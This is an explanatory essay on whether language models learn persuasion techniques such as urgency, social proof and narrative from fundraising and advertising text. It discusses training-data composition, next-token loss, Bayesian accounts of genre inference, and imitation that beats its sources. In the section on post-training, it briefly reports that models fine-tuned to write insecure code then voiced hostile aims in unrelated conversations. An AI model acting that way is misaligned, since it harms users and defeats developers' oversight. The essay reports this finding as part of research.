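# Do language models learn effective rhetorical strategies from persuasive text?

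## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write persuasive text. In experiments, reading a model's arguments or talking with a model often changes people's opinions about as much as hearing from another person does, and sometimes more. No one has established why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI and its risks published in February, lists how AI manipulation works among the gaps in the evidence.

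Language models learn from text that includes fundraising letters, advertisements, editorials and campaign material, much of it written by people whose job was to change minds. In April 2026, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg suggested that models may have picked up from such writing a wider set of persuasion techniques than any single human writer has, and that this might help explain why donation appeals written by models do better than those written by humans. This suggestion combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

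### How a language model gets its abilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, where a piece is a word or part of a word. After "Please give what you", a good model puts most of the probability on "can". To write, the program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training and not by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict each next piece of a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right piece slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the model forms internal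 representations of patterns in the data as it trains. The report gives the example of poetry. A model trained on enough 19th-century romantic verse can recognise new poems in that style and write its own without being given the rules.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it turns a program that continues text into an assistant or tunes it for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce chosen example texts, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores can come from people or from a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs. So if a model includes a deadline in a charity appeal, it could have learned to do so from at least two sources, the thousands of fundraising emails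 in its pretraining data or raters who preferred pushier answers.

### Persuasion and three of its techniques

Definitions of persuasion differ on whether it has to succeed. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines it as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person stays free to choose. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as the widely adopted definition. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any intentional attempt to change attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a given direction, and then examines the effect on the recipients. The second definition suits research on models better because it separates the attempt from the result.

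The result is the persuasive effect, which is the change in attitude or behaviour that a message causes relative to a comparison group that saw a different message or none. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) distinguishes changes in attitude, in intention and in actual behaviour, and adds a common stand-in, which is to ask readers how persuasive a message seems. These ratings can overstate real influence, and an actual donation is better evidence than a high rating.

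A persuasion technique is a recognisable way of making a message more convincing. Catalogues of techniques vary in length. The psychologist Robert Cialdini's famous catalogue had six principles (reciprocity, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity), and his website, Influence at Work, now lists unity as a seventh on its page *The Science of Persuasion*. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) sorted model replies using a catalogue of 40 techniques in 15 families. The suggestion by Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg concerns three techniques.

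Urgency gives the reader a reason to act now, such as a deadline, a shortage or a worsening emergency. It is related to Cialdini's principle of scarcity, the tendency to value a thing more when there is little of it. Social proof points to what other people do or approve of. In a 2007 article from the W. P. Carey School of Business, Cialdini says it is stronger when those people are numerous or resemble the reader. Narrative framing presents a case as a story about particular people and events. It is not one of Cialdini's principles.

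Here is an invented appeal with all three:

> Amina, who is nine, walks two hours every morning for water that makes her brother ill (narrative framing). Twelve hundred families in your town have already helped pay for a well in her village (social proof). The drilling team leaves on Friday (urgency). Please give $5 today.

The social proof has both of Cialdini's amplifiers, because there are many families and they live where the reader lives. A plainer appeal could make the same request: "Unsafe water causes disease in rural districts. A well costs $6,000 and serves 300 people. Please give $5." Only an experiment can show whether the plain version would raise less money.

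These techniques are not inherently dishonest. The drilling team may really be leaving on Friday. Researchers often distinguish manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they disagree about where to draw the line. The line between a technique and plain information is also unclear. Poungpeth and colleagues describe a model telling a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. They count this as social proof, but it is also a fact the student might be glad to know.

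### The hypothesis

In two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg found that charity appeals written by models drew slightly larger donations than those written by people. They suggest that models may have learned how persuasive writing combines urgency, social proof and emotional narrative from the large quantity of fundraising appeals, news and advocacy in their training data. On this account, any one human writer has a narrower repertoire, meaning the set of techniques the writer can use, not how often each one appears.

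Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg suggest that models may have learned effective rhetorical strategies from persuasive text, but they call this and their other explanations speculative. Model prose may simply be more polished, or models may use moral and emotional language more effectively. These alternatives overlap with the hypothesis, since an emotional story consists of emotional words and polish presumably also comes from training on text. The hypothesis differs in attributing the advantage to identifiable techniques and their combination. The researchers leave open whether the difference lies in rhetoric, fluency or something subtler, and propose analysing the texts more closely to find out.

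They give little evidence that the techniques are effective, citing only the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which pools seven studies with 17,422 participants. It compares models with people as persuaders and finds practically no difference overall (a standardised difference of 0.02, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). To explain why results varied between studies, it looks at the model, the format of the conversation and the subject. It does not isolate any single technique, and none of the seven studies is about charitable giving. The hypothesis may still be right, but it needs other evidence.

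### Six claims

For the hypothesis to hold, all of these must be true:

1. The training text contains a great deal of persuasive writing.
2. Learning to predict that text gives a model the techniques in it, and not merely the topics and stock phrases.
3. Models use these techniques when they write.
4. The range of techniques that models use is wider than one human writer's.
5. The techniques work, in that they change what readers think or do.
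6. The techniques account for the advantage of models over people.

None of them follows from the one before.

A model trained on fundraising appeals might learn little more than their phrases. It could reproduce "your gift will be matched until midnight" but be unable to come up with a sensible deadline for a cause that has never had one.

A model might also have a technique and seldom use it. Poungpeth and colleagues compared 7,657 turns by models in simulated conversations with 372 replies people posted on Reddit. Time pressure and injunctive norms (appeals to what others think one ought to do) appeared in the human replies but were rare or absent in the models'. The researchers mention two possible explanations: models may lack the social leverage that these techniques rely on, or developers may have trained them to avoid using it. The conversations were about advice and information,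 so a model instructed to raise money may behave differently.

A model can use persuasive techniques without having as wide a range of them as an experienced fundraiser. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 70% of the persuasive outputs of LLaMA, a model from Meta, relied heavily on a single strategy, the quality of the argument.

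A wide range of techniques can include many that don't work. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades anyone. A deadline that persuades one reader may irritate another, and an appeal that uses three techniques in four sentences may strike some people as a sales pitch.

A technique can increase donations without explaining why model-written appeals raise more than human ones. Suppose a deadline adds one cent to the average gift, whoever writes the appeal. If 60% of model-written appeals and 20% of human ones have a deadline, then deadlines account for (0.6 − 0.2) × 1 cent = 0.4 cents of the difference in average gift between the two groups. If both groups use deadlines equally often, deadlines account for none of the difference. In general, the part of the advantage that techniques explain is the sum of (*m* − *h*) × *e* over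 all techniques, where *m* and *h* are the shares of model and human appeals that contain a technique and *e* is its effect. This sum assumes that each technique acts independently of the others and works equally well whoever uses it. The hypothesis is about combinations of techniques, so a proper test would have to drop the first assumption and check, for instance, whether a deadline raises gifts more after a story than without one.

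The hypothesis could also be wrong about where the techniques come from. Models could out-persuade people by using urgency, social proof and stories, but have picked up these techniques in post-training. The techniques would then explain the models' advantage, but exposure to persuasive text in pretraining would not explain the techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues found that models from different developers lean on different techniques. Alibaba's Qwen3 used positive emotion unusually often, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did the same with framing, the choice of which side of a matter to stress. They take this as a sign that training data and post-training decisions shape a model's persuasive habits, but the differences they found could come from either one.

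### Three senses of learning a technique

"Learned" can mean three things here. A model might count as having learned urgency if it can recognise it, for example by picking out "the drilling team leaves on Friday" in the appeal above. A second sense requires the model to produce urgency, say by writing a fitting deadline for a food bank. The most demanding sense requires it to predict when urgency works, including whether a deadline will raise or lower donations from a particular group of readers. Researchers already make a similar distinction. Bozdag and colleagues treat AI as a persuader and AI as a judge of persuasion as separate topics.

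In people, these abilities tend to occur together, especially with the ability to state a definition, but in models they need not. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example under set constraints, and 40% of those that asked it to edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. When asked whether an example fitted the concept, it was wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. In one case GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly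 judged that they did not rhyme.

Those models are old, and current ones probably fail less often. But the result is a good reason not to infer too much from a chatbot's ability to define social proof.

A model that can produce a technique may also fail to use it when it would work. LLaMA tended to use an argument-heavy strategy, which was one of the less effective ones in tests by Ju and colleagues that used language models as listeners. It could write in other ways when instructed, but it began to use the more successful strategies more often without instruction only after further training towards them.

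The hypothesis requires that a model can produce effective rhetorical strategies. Whether the model must also be able to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones depends on its training text. If fundraisers drop the appeals that fail, and the surviving appeals dominate the training text, a model can use effective strategies just by copying what it was trained on. If the text also contains failed appeals that aren't labeled as failures, copying will lead the model to write like the average appeal, and it would need some other way to learn which appeals work.

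## How much persuasive writing is in the training text, and does it show what worked?

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The pages aren't labeled by purpose, so researchers have to classify them to estimate how much is persuasive. Their estimates range from under 2% to nearly 20%, partly because they disagree about what counts as persuasive.

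### What kinds of pages a crawl contains

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model predicts) from Common Crawl, a large public web archive. They defined 24 formats, had a large language model label sample pages by format, and trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifier agreed with it 92% of the time.

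Personal blogs are the largest format, with 22.9% of the corpus, followed by product pages at 11.5% and news articles at 9.0%. News from organisations makes up 3.4%, including press releases and non-profits' blog posts. Spam and short advertisements account for 2.2%, and organisations' "about" pages for 1.7%.

Product pages, organisational news, advertisements and about pages make up 18.8% of the corpus. Most of them promote something, though a press release can be purely factual. The total also leaves out a good deal of persuasion. Editorials are grouped with obituaries and memoirs under nonfiction writing (6.6%), and people often argue for their opinions in blogs and comment sections. Activism and political campaigns are classified by topic, under politics (7.9%), and can appear in any format.

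In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted the English part of HPLT 2.0 by register, a variety of language tied to a situation and a purpose. HPLT 2.0 is a public corpus built by a European consortium. Its English part has about 421 billion tokens of informational persuasion (the register of advertisements and commercial sites), 416 billion of opinion and 404 billion of news. Each is 14% or 15% of the total for the nine main registers, though these shares are rough because one page can carry several labels.

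Human readers found much less persuasive writing. Biber, Egbert and Davies, in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, paid 908 people to classify 48,571 English pages collected in late 2012, with four people judging each page. News and sports reports made up 21.4% of the pages and opinion about 11%. Informational persuasion, a category that includes editorials and descriptions meant to sell, made up 1.6%.

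That figure counts only pages on which at least three of the four readers agreed, and they seldom agreed about persuasion. All four chose the label for 216 pages, while only one reader chose it for 4,506. Counting every page that at least one reader labeled as persuasion would put the share above 10%. The sample may also have included too few sales pages. Biber and colleagues found their pages by searching Google for common word sequences such as "is not the", and they dropped pages with fewer than 75 words. A shop page made of prices and bullet points could lack those sequences and also be too short.

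So the low figure is compatible with the higher ones. Readers may disagree about whether a hotel's description on its own website is information or advertising, so the count depends on who classifies the text. Even at 1.6%, a corpus of several trillion tokens would contain tens of billions of tokens of persuasive text, far more than any person could read. The first of the six claims, that the training text contains a great deal of persuasive writing, is well supported for public web corpora.

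### Where fundraising fits

None of these schemes has a category for fundraising, so its share of the text is unknown. In Wettig and colleagues' scheme, a charity's donation page could be classed as a product page, organisational news, an about page or an advertisement, and a plea for a sick neighbour might count as a personal blog. The share is probably small, since shops presumably far outnumber charities online.

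Crawls also miss much of what fundraisers write. Letters and emails reach a crawler only if someone posts them on a public page. Software that extracts a page's main text often removes the banners and boxes around it, where many sites ask for money. Very short appeals may be left out too. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested posts of at most 280 characters, and the model-written ones averaged 36 words. A page containing only a post of that length would have been too short for the 2012 sample.

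However, training text can contain examples of urgency, social proof and stories even without any charity websites. Shops create urgency by announcing that a sale ends on Sunday, and use social proof by saying that 10,000 customers can't be wrong. More than half of the pages that Biber and colleagues studied had a narrative purpose, alone or mixed with another. These examples don't show whether what a model learns about deadlines from shop advertising carries over to appeals for famine relief.

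### What developers take out

Developers don't train on a raw crawl. They usually remove junk and duplicates, and many then use a quality filter, a program that scores each page so that they can keep the best ones. Wettig and colleagues applied two such filters to their corpus and kept the top-scoring 30 billion tokens each time. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext looks for pages that resemble a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Both change the mix a great deal:

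| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisations' about pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Nonfiction writing, including editorials | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
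| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of the four promotional formats from 18.8% to 8.6%, and DCLM-fasttext cuts it to 5.1%. The share of editorials, essays and other professional nonfiction rises by two-thirds or more. A model trained on the filtered text therefore gets proportionally less sales copy and more argument. If charities' appeals resemble sales pages, the filters probably remove many of them too, though nobody has reported checking this.

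Developers have a practical reason to filter this way, since sales text does little for test scores. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one register at a time and gave them nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on informational persuasion, the register that includes sales text, was among the three worst, and the one trained on news also did badly. Surprisingly, the model trained on opinion was fourth best, and adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the average score considerably. None of the nine tests measures whether a model can persuade anyone, so a developer who chooses data by these scores will cut advertisements whether or not they teach persuasion.

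Removing duplicates can increase the share of persuasive text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. In most of these languages, narrative text is the most common register, especially news reports. In the larger European languages, informational persuasion, mostly description intended to sell, is as common or more common. Blogs and encyclopedia articles were more prominent in the previous version, HPLT 2.0. Oepen and colleagues think this is probably because they used to remove near-copies only within each crawl or collection, which left many copies of the same Wikipedia articles, and now remove them across all crawls. They also retrained their classifier and used almost five times as much Common Crawl material, so duplicates may not explain the whole change.

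Removing near-copies from the training text also removes some of the evidence a model could use to learn which appeals worked. A charity may run a successful appeal every December, and other charities may copy it, so how often an appeal recurs is a weak sign that it worked.

Licensing affects news most visibly. Some publishers block AI companies' crawlers and others sell access to their archives, so the amount of news and editorial writing in a model's training text depends partly on contracts. Charities have less reason to block crawlers from their appeals. It is unclear how much these arrangements change the share of persuasive text, because the leading developers do not publish their full training mixtures. Wettig and colleagues note that Meta's report on Llama 3 only briefly mentions using classifiers to reduce "over-represented" kinds of data. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4.5, the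 model that wrote the winning donation appeals, was trained on. All the shares above describe public corpora, so they are only a guide to that model's training text.

### Does the text record results?

A charity writes an appeal before any donations arrive, so the text can't include how much it raised. The charity may later learn that one letter raised $40,000 and another $900, but it usually keeps those figures in its own records, so a web crawl can include both letters without showing which raised more.

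Web crawls do not reliably leave out failed persuasive writing either. About 3,700 of the 53,424 pages that Biber and colleagues first selected had vanished within seven months, but an archive that had already copied those pages would still have them. Pages also disappear for many reasons, including a campaign meeting its target and closing.

Some kinds of text do record results, with varying reliability:

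- Crowdfunding pages show the request and the sum raised side by side. The sum also depends on the cause, on how many friends the organiser has, and on whether the crawler came on the second day or the last.
- Marketing manuals tell the reader what works, often with sample letters. Many of their claims rest on the author's experience, and a model cannot tell from the wording which of them anyone has tested.
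- Reports of A/B tests are better evidence. In an A/B test, an organisation sends two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and compares the responses. But a company that sells fundraising software has more reason to publish a test in which a countdown clock doubled donations than one in which it did nothing.
- Published experiments are the most careful source, yet they mostly report averages. The article by Caffier and colleagues gives the mean donation for each group of appeals. To find out which individual post did well, one would need the data files that they put in an online repository.
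- In the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. Here the argument and the reader's verdict sit in the same thread, which is unusually direct. The verdict comes from people who volunteered to hear the other side, and it concerns opinions, not money.
- Like counts exist for an enormous number of posts, but a like costs nothing and the count depends heavily on how many people saw the post. Researchers have trained models on pairs of tweets with different like counts, but that is a deliberate later step and not something a crawl supplies by itself.

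Reader comments are a vaguer record of what worked. In the 2012 sample, between 27% and 37% of the pages in each of four registers, including informational persuasion, had comments. A comment such as "Just donated!" links a reader's action to the text, but commenters presumably argue with the author or with each other more often.

Even where a page displays a result, the result may not reach the model. Text extraction can delete a number or separate it from its post, and a model can learn very little from a stray "1.2K" in the middle of a page. Extraction can also leave in text it should have removed. Fluent speakers who inspected samples of HPLT 3.0 found leftovers such as navigation menus or cut-off text in roughly 29% to 43% of the English pages.

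The training text shows much more of what persuaders write than of what their readers then do, which limits what a model can learn by predicting that text.

### Using a technique and explaining it

A training corpus can contain both appeals that use urgency and advice that explains it. An appeal such as "The drilling team leaves on Friday" shows what a deadline looks like in context, where it goes and how strongly to put it, but gives no reason for it. Advice such as "Give donors a deadline, or they will put the letter aside" gives the technique's name, its purpose and a claim that it works, but no example.

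Some texts both name persuasive techniques and give examples of them. The survey by Bozdag and colleagues has a table that pairs techniques with sample anti-smoking messages. For "negative emotion appeal", the example is a message asking the smoker to imagine the pain of the people who love them. A model trained on this table could connect the label with the wording, but it would not learn whether the message made anyone quit, because the table does not give results.

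Quality filters probably favour text that explains persuasion over text that persuades. FineWeb-Edu cuts the share of product pages by almost two-thirds, nearly doubles the share of tutorials and more than triples the share of academic writing. A textbook chapter on why people respond to donation deadlines is likely to score higher for educational value than an appeal to "Donate before midnight". The FineWeb-Edu figures cover all subjects, so they don't prove that the balance shifts for persuasion. If it does, filtered text would help a model define techniques more than use them, and would also contain more of the published research that reports results.

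### "Millions of fundraising appeals"

Caffier and colleagues write that models may have learned from "millions of fundraising appeals, news articles, and advocacy texts". They cite no source for the number, and it is almost certainly too low if it covers all three kinds of text together. The news in the English part of HPLT 2.0 alone would come to about 450 million pages, at around 900 tokens a page.

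The stronger claim that the training text contains millions of fundraising appeals alone is plausible. HPLT 3.0, a web corpus, has about 18 billion English documents, so it would contain three million appeals if only one document in 6,000 were an appeal. Some would be repeats, because the corpus still removes English duplicates only within each crawl. Nobody has counted the appeals, and a count for HPLT would not show how many GPT-4.5 was trained on.

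The hypothesis concerns only which combinations of techniques "are used" in such writing, and the training text is well suited to teaching that. A model could learn which combinations raise more money only from the much smaller body of text that reports results, unless fundraisers mostly repeat what works.

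## How could predicting text teach a persuasion technique?

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the next words, not on whether a text persuaded anyone. A model can still learn persuasion techniques this way, because appeals follow patterns, and learning these patterns improves its predictions.

### The loss

The number that pretraining lowers is the next-token loss. For a text made of the pieces *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

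> loss = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*(*x*₁) + ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + ln *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece, given all the pieces before it. A piece with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and less likely pieces add more.

If the invented appeal for a village well is cut off after "The drilling team leaves on", a model that has learned only grammar might spread its probability over days, dates and means of transport, and give "Friday" 2%. That word would add −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the sum. A model that has also learned that appeals tend to set deadlines a few days away might give "Friday" 20%, which would add only about 1.6. Training gradually moves the first model towards the second. Over many appeals, a model could learn where a deadline goes and how writers phrase it, even if no text explained what deadlines are for.

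The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If 30% of fundraising appeals of a certain kind go on to mention a deadline, the best prediction is a 30% chance of a deadline, whether or not deadlines raise money.

### Inferring what kind of text this is

The next word depends on the genre of the text and on what its author is trying to do, and the text often states neither. One account of language models therefore treats genre, aim and technique as hidden variables. Let *z* stand for one combination of them, such as a charity appeal that asks for small gifts and uses a deadline. The probability of a whole text is then a sum over every possible *z*:

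> *p*(text) = Σ *p*(*z*) × *p*(text | *z*)

Given the first part of a text, the context, the prediction for the next piece is also a sum:

> *p*(next piece | context) = Σ *p*(*z* | context) × *p*(next piece | *z*, context)

By Bayes' rule, *p*(*z* | context) is proportional to *p*(*z*) × *p*(context | *z*). So a combination is more probable if it was common in the training text and if it fits the words so far.

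The idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with first interpreting it this way, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In their example, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, put the most probability on "Polish". Lists like this are rare in ordinary text, but biographies often go from a name to a nationality, and the examples point to that pattern. For artificial text with a known set of hidden patterns, Xie and colleagues proved that the right pattern comes to outweigh the others as examples accumulate, provided it is in the training text and differs enough from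 the rest. They also trained small networks on artificial text, and the ability to learn from examples depended on the text having hidden patterns.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, applied the idea to authors, with their beliefs, desires and intentions as the hidden variables. He generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by three types of author. The first type believed one set of facts, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on the articles without author labels. From the network's internal state halfway through an article, he could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the network wrote statements of that type 89% of the time.

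Andreas also recounts an earlier experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy, and forcing that unit high or low made the network write praise or complaints. The experiment shows that predicting text can produce an internal variable for what a writer is trying to convey, and that this variable affects what the network writes, although a reviewer's attitude is much simpler than a fundraiser's strategy.

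More recent work has looked for this sum inside networks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences such as the rolls of loaded dice, each from one die in a fixed set. Each model's internal state was a blend of directions, one for each die, and each die's share of the blend was close to the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after the rolls so far. For dice outside the training set, the models relied on a separate part of their internal state, which developed only if training had included enough different dice. In an instruction-tuned language model, the blend of personas, or characters the model can play, also shifted with the evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

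The account broke down when Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random characters, because no short summary of the earlier brackets was enough to predict the later ones. Appeals also have long-range structure, though it is looser, such as a closing line that returns to Amina. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites another objection, that language models break a rule any true Bayesian learner follows. If the order of the observations carries no information, the learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. The sum over hidden variables therefore approximates what models do, and the approximation is better for simple patterns than for long texts.

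### What "write a donation appeal" changes

Suppose a model's training text about charities is 60% news reports, 39% encyclopedia entries and 1% appeals. The next words in the context are "Please give". With invented figures for how likely those words are in each kind of text, Bayes' rule gives:

| Kind of text | Share before | Chance of "Please give" | Share after | Chance that a deadline follows |
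|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 60% | 0.01% | 10.6% | 2% |
| Encyclopedia entry | 39% | 0.001% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Donation appeal | 1% | 5% | 88.7% | 40% |

Those two words raise the chance of a deadline from 1.6% (0.60 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%) to about 36%, without any change to the network's weights.

The instruction "Write a donation appeal", however, probably appears on the web mostly in writing courses and briefs for copywriters. A model that has only been pretrained might continue it with a word limit or a second exercise. If it did write an appeal, the result might resemble a sample answer more than anything a charity has sent out.

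Post-training makes a model much more likely to answer a request. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training then selects and refines one, the helpful assistant. It cites models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests that then expressed hostile aims in unrelated conversations. This would make sense if the training made malicious characters more probable. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, so that writing it was no sign of malice, the models did not become hostile in other conversations. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. If it is right, a model asked for a fundraising appeal writes what the assistant character would write, and that character draws on fundraisers' writing without being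 a fundraiser.

*R²A* (2026) distinguishes the selection of a persona from its realisation, which is how well the model writes in that role. A model could select the persona of an experienced fundraiser and still write a weak appeal.

The prompt also affects which techniques a model uses. Caffier and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 and the human writers in their first experiment the same instructions, which invited emotionally engaging language, ruled out false claims and added some urgency by requiring "a clear call to action to donate now". Emotional language in the model's posts is therefore weak evidence of a strategy that it learned in pretraining. The instructions did not mention social proof or stories, and the ban on false claims may have made both less likely, since the model had no donor counts or real patients to cite.

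### Common techniques and effective ones

Suppose fundraisers use two techniques. Technique A appears in 80% of appeals, and 2% of readers respond to it. Technique B appears in the other 20%, and 4% of readers respond to it. A model that imitates the appeals exactly uses A and B in the same proportions, so its average response rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%. A model that always used B would get 4%, but it would have a higher loss because it would predict B where the text has A.

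Fundraisers can improve the mix before the model ever sees it. Say they recopy appeals in proportion to the response each one got. A's share is then proportional to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and B's to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which makes two thirds A and one third B. Repeating this doubles the ratio of B to A each time:

| Rounds of recopying | Share of A | Share of B | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 2.40% |
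| 1 | 67% | 33% | 2.67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 3.00% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 3.33% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 3.60% |

A model trained on the text from the fourth round would get a 3.6% response rate by imitating it, without any information about results. But B would need nine rounds to reach 99% of appeals, and older appeals stay on the web, which lowers B's share of the training text.

Real persuaders can't copy effective techniques accurately, because they often don't know which ones worked. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive predicted the results poorly, and how well they did depended on the context. Experiments did help campaigns find the better advertisements, but mainly campaigns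 that could afford to run them, and campaigns without test results have to copy whatever looks good.

A prompt can also shift the mix. If the training text marked every appeal that had won a gift, a prompt asking for such an appeal would raise B's share from 20% to 0.8 / 2.4, or one third, the same as one round of recopying. A label giving the response rate of a whole mailing would be far more useful, since a 4% response to a large mailing almost rules out A. Little of the training text has either label, so a model asked for a "persuasive" appeal may imitate writers who were trying hard to persuade, whether or not they succeeded.

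Andreas describes a similar problem with facts. The TruthfulQA test consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, models gave true answers about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Describing the author's aim thus got the models to give more true answers than they did by default. These models date from 2022 or earlier, and current ones have had far more training in accuracy. But the web has far more text identifying which answers are true than text identifying which appeals raised money.

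### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

A model trained to imitate people can do better than the best of them, which *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls transcendence. The paper first proves that plain imitation can't achieve this if all the sources face the same situations equally often. The model's output is then an average of theirs, and an average can't be higher than the highest value in it.

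A low temperature gets around this. Temperature is a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option as often as its probability says, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move and 10% make each of six different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. Near 0 it almost always plays the best move, even though most players blunder, because no single blunder is as common.

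Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on public game records, giving them the moves and outcomes but no ratings, rules or view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a limited number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Stronger players' moves varied less in the positions that Zhang and colleagues could compare, so a vote probably helped less.

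*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with facts. Simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, and each got only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on text from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' errors were independent and the correct answer was the most common one.

The vote fails when many people make the same mistake. If the 60% of chess players who go wrong all make the same blunder, the low-temperature model makes it every time. In the fundraising example, it would always choose technique A and get a 2% response, which is worse than plain imitation would get.

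### Do persuaders make the same mistakes?

Writers surely make some of their mistakes independently. One misspells "research", another leaves out a word, and a third writes a clumsy sentence. At any point most writers get it right, so a model that favours the common choice produces cleaner prose than most of them. This could give models an advantage in polish even if they had learned no technique beyond competent writing.

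Following the majority doesn't correct mistakes about strategy that most persuaders share. If most charities open with their own history and this bores readers, the majority choice is still the boring opening. The evidence on whether persuaders share such mistakes is indirect. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of campaign messages. A Yale University press release on the study, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), reports that the professionals did no better than laypeople on 172 messages about 21 issues. This doesn't show that the professionals share the same mistakes, since people who predict poorly individually can still be right as a group if their errors differ, as the simulated experts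 were.

Two studies from the Covid-19 pandemic come closer. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would promote mask-wearing. Their predictions correlated with the results, but all three groups overestimated the effects. Averaging predictions can't remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. But if people overestimated every message equally, the ranking wouldn't change, and a writer needs only the ranking to choose between messages.

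*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* gives less support to the idea that a vote can identify persuasive messages. In its pre-tests, readers' pooled ratings put several messages ahead of a control message. The researchers then tested how four messages affected people's intentions. All four did better than no message, but across three studies none of them consistently beat a standard public health message. Differences between short messages may be too small for anyone to judge, in which case a vote would reveal little.

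Neither study looked at what persuaders write, which is what a model imitates. Still, the studies give little reason to expect the most common strategy to be the best.

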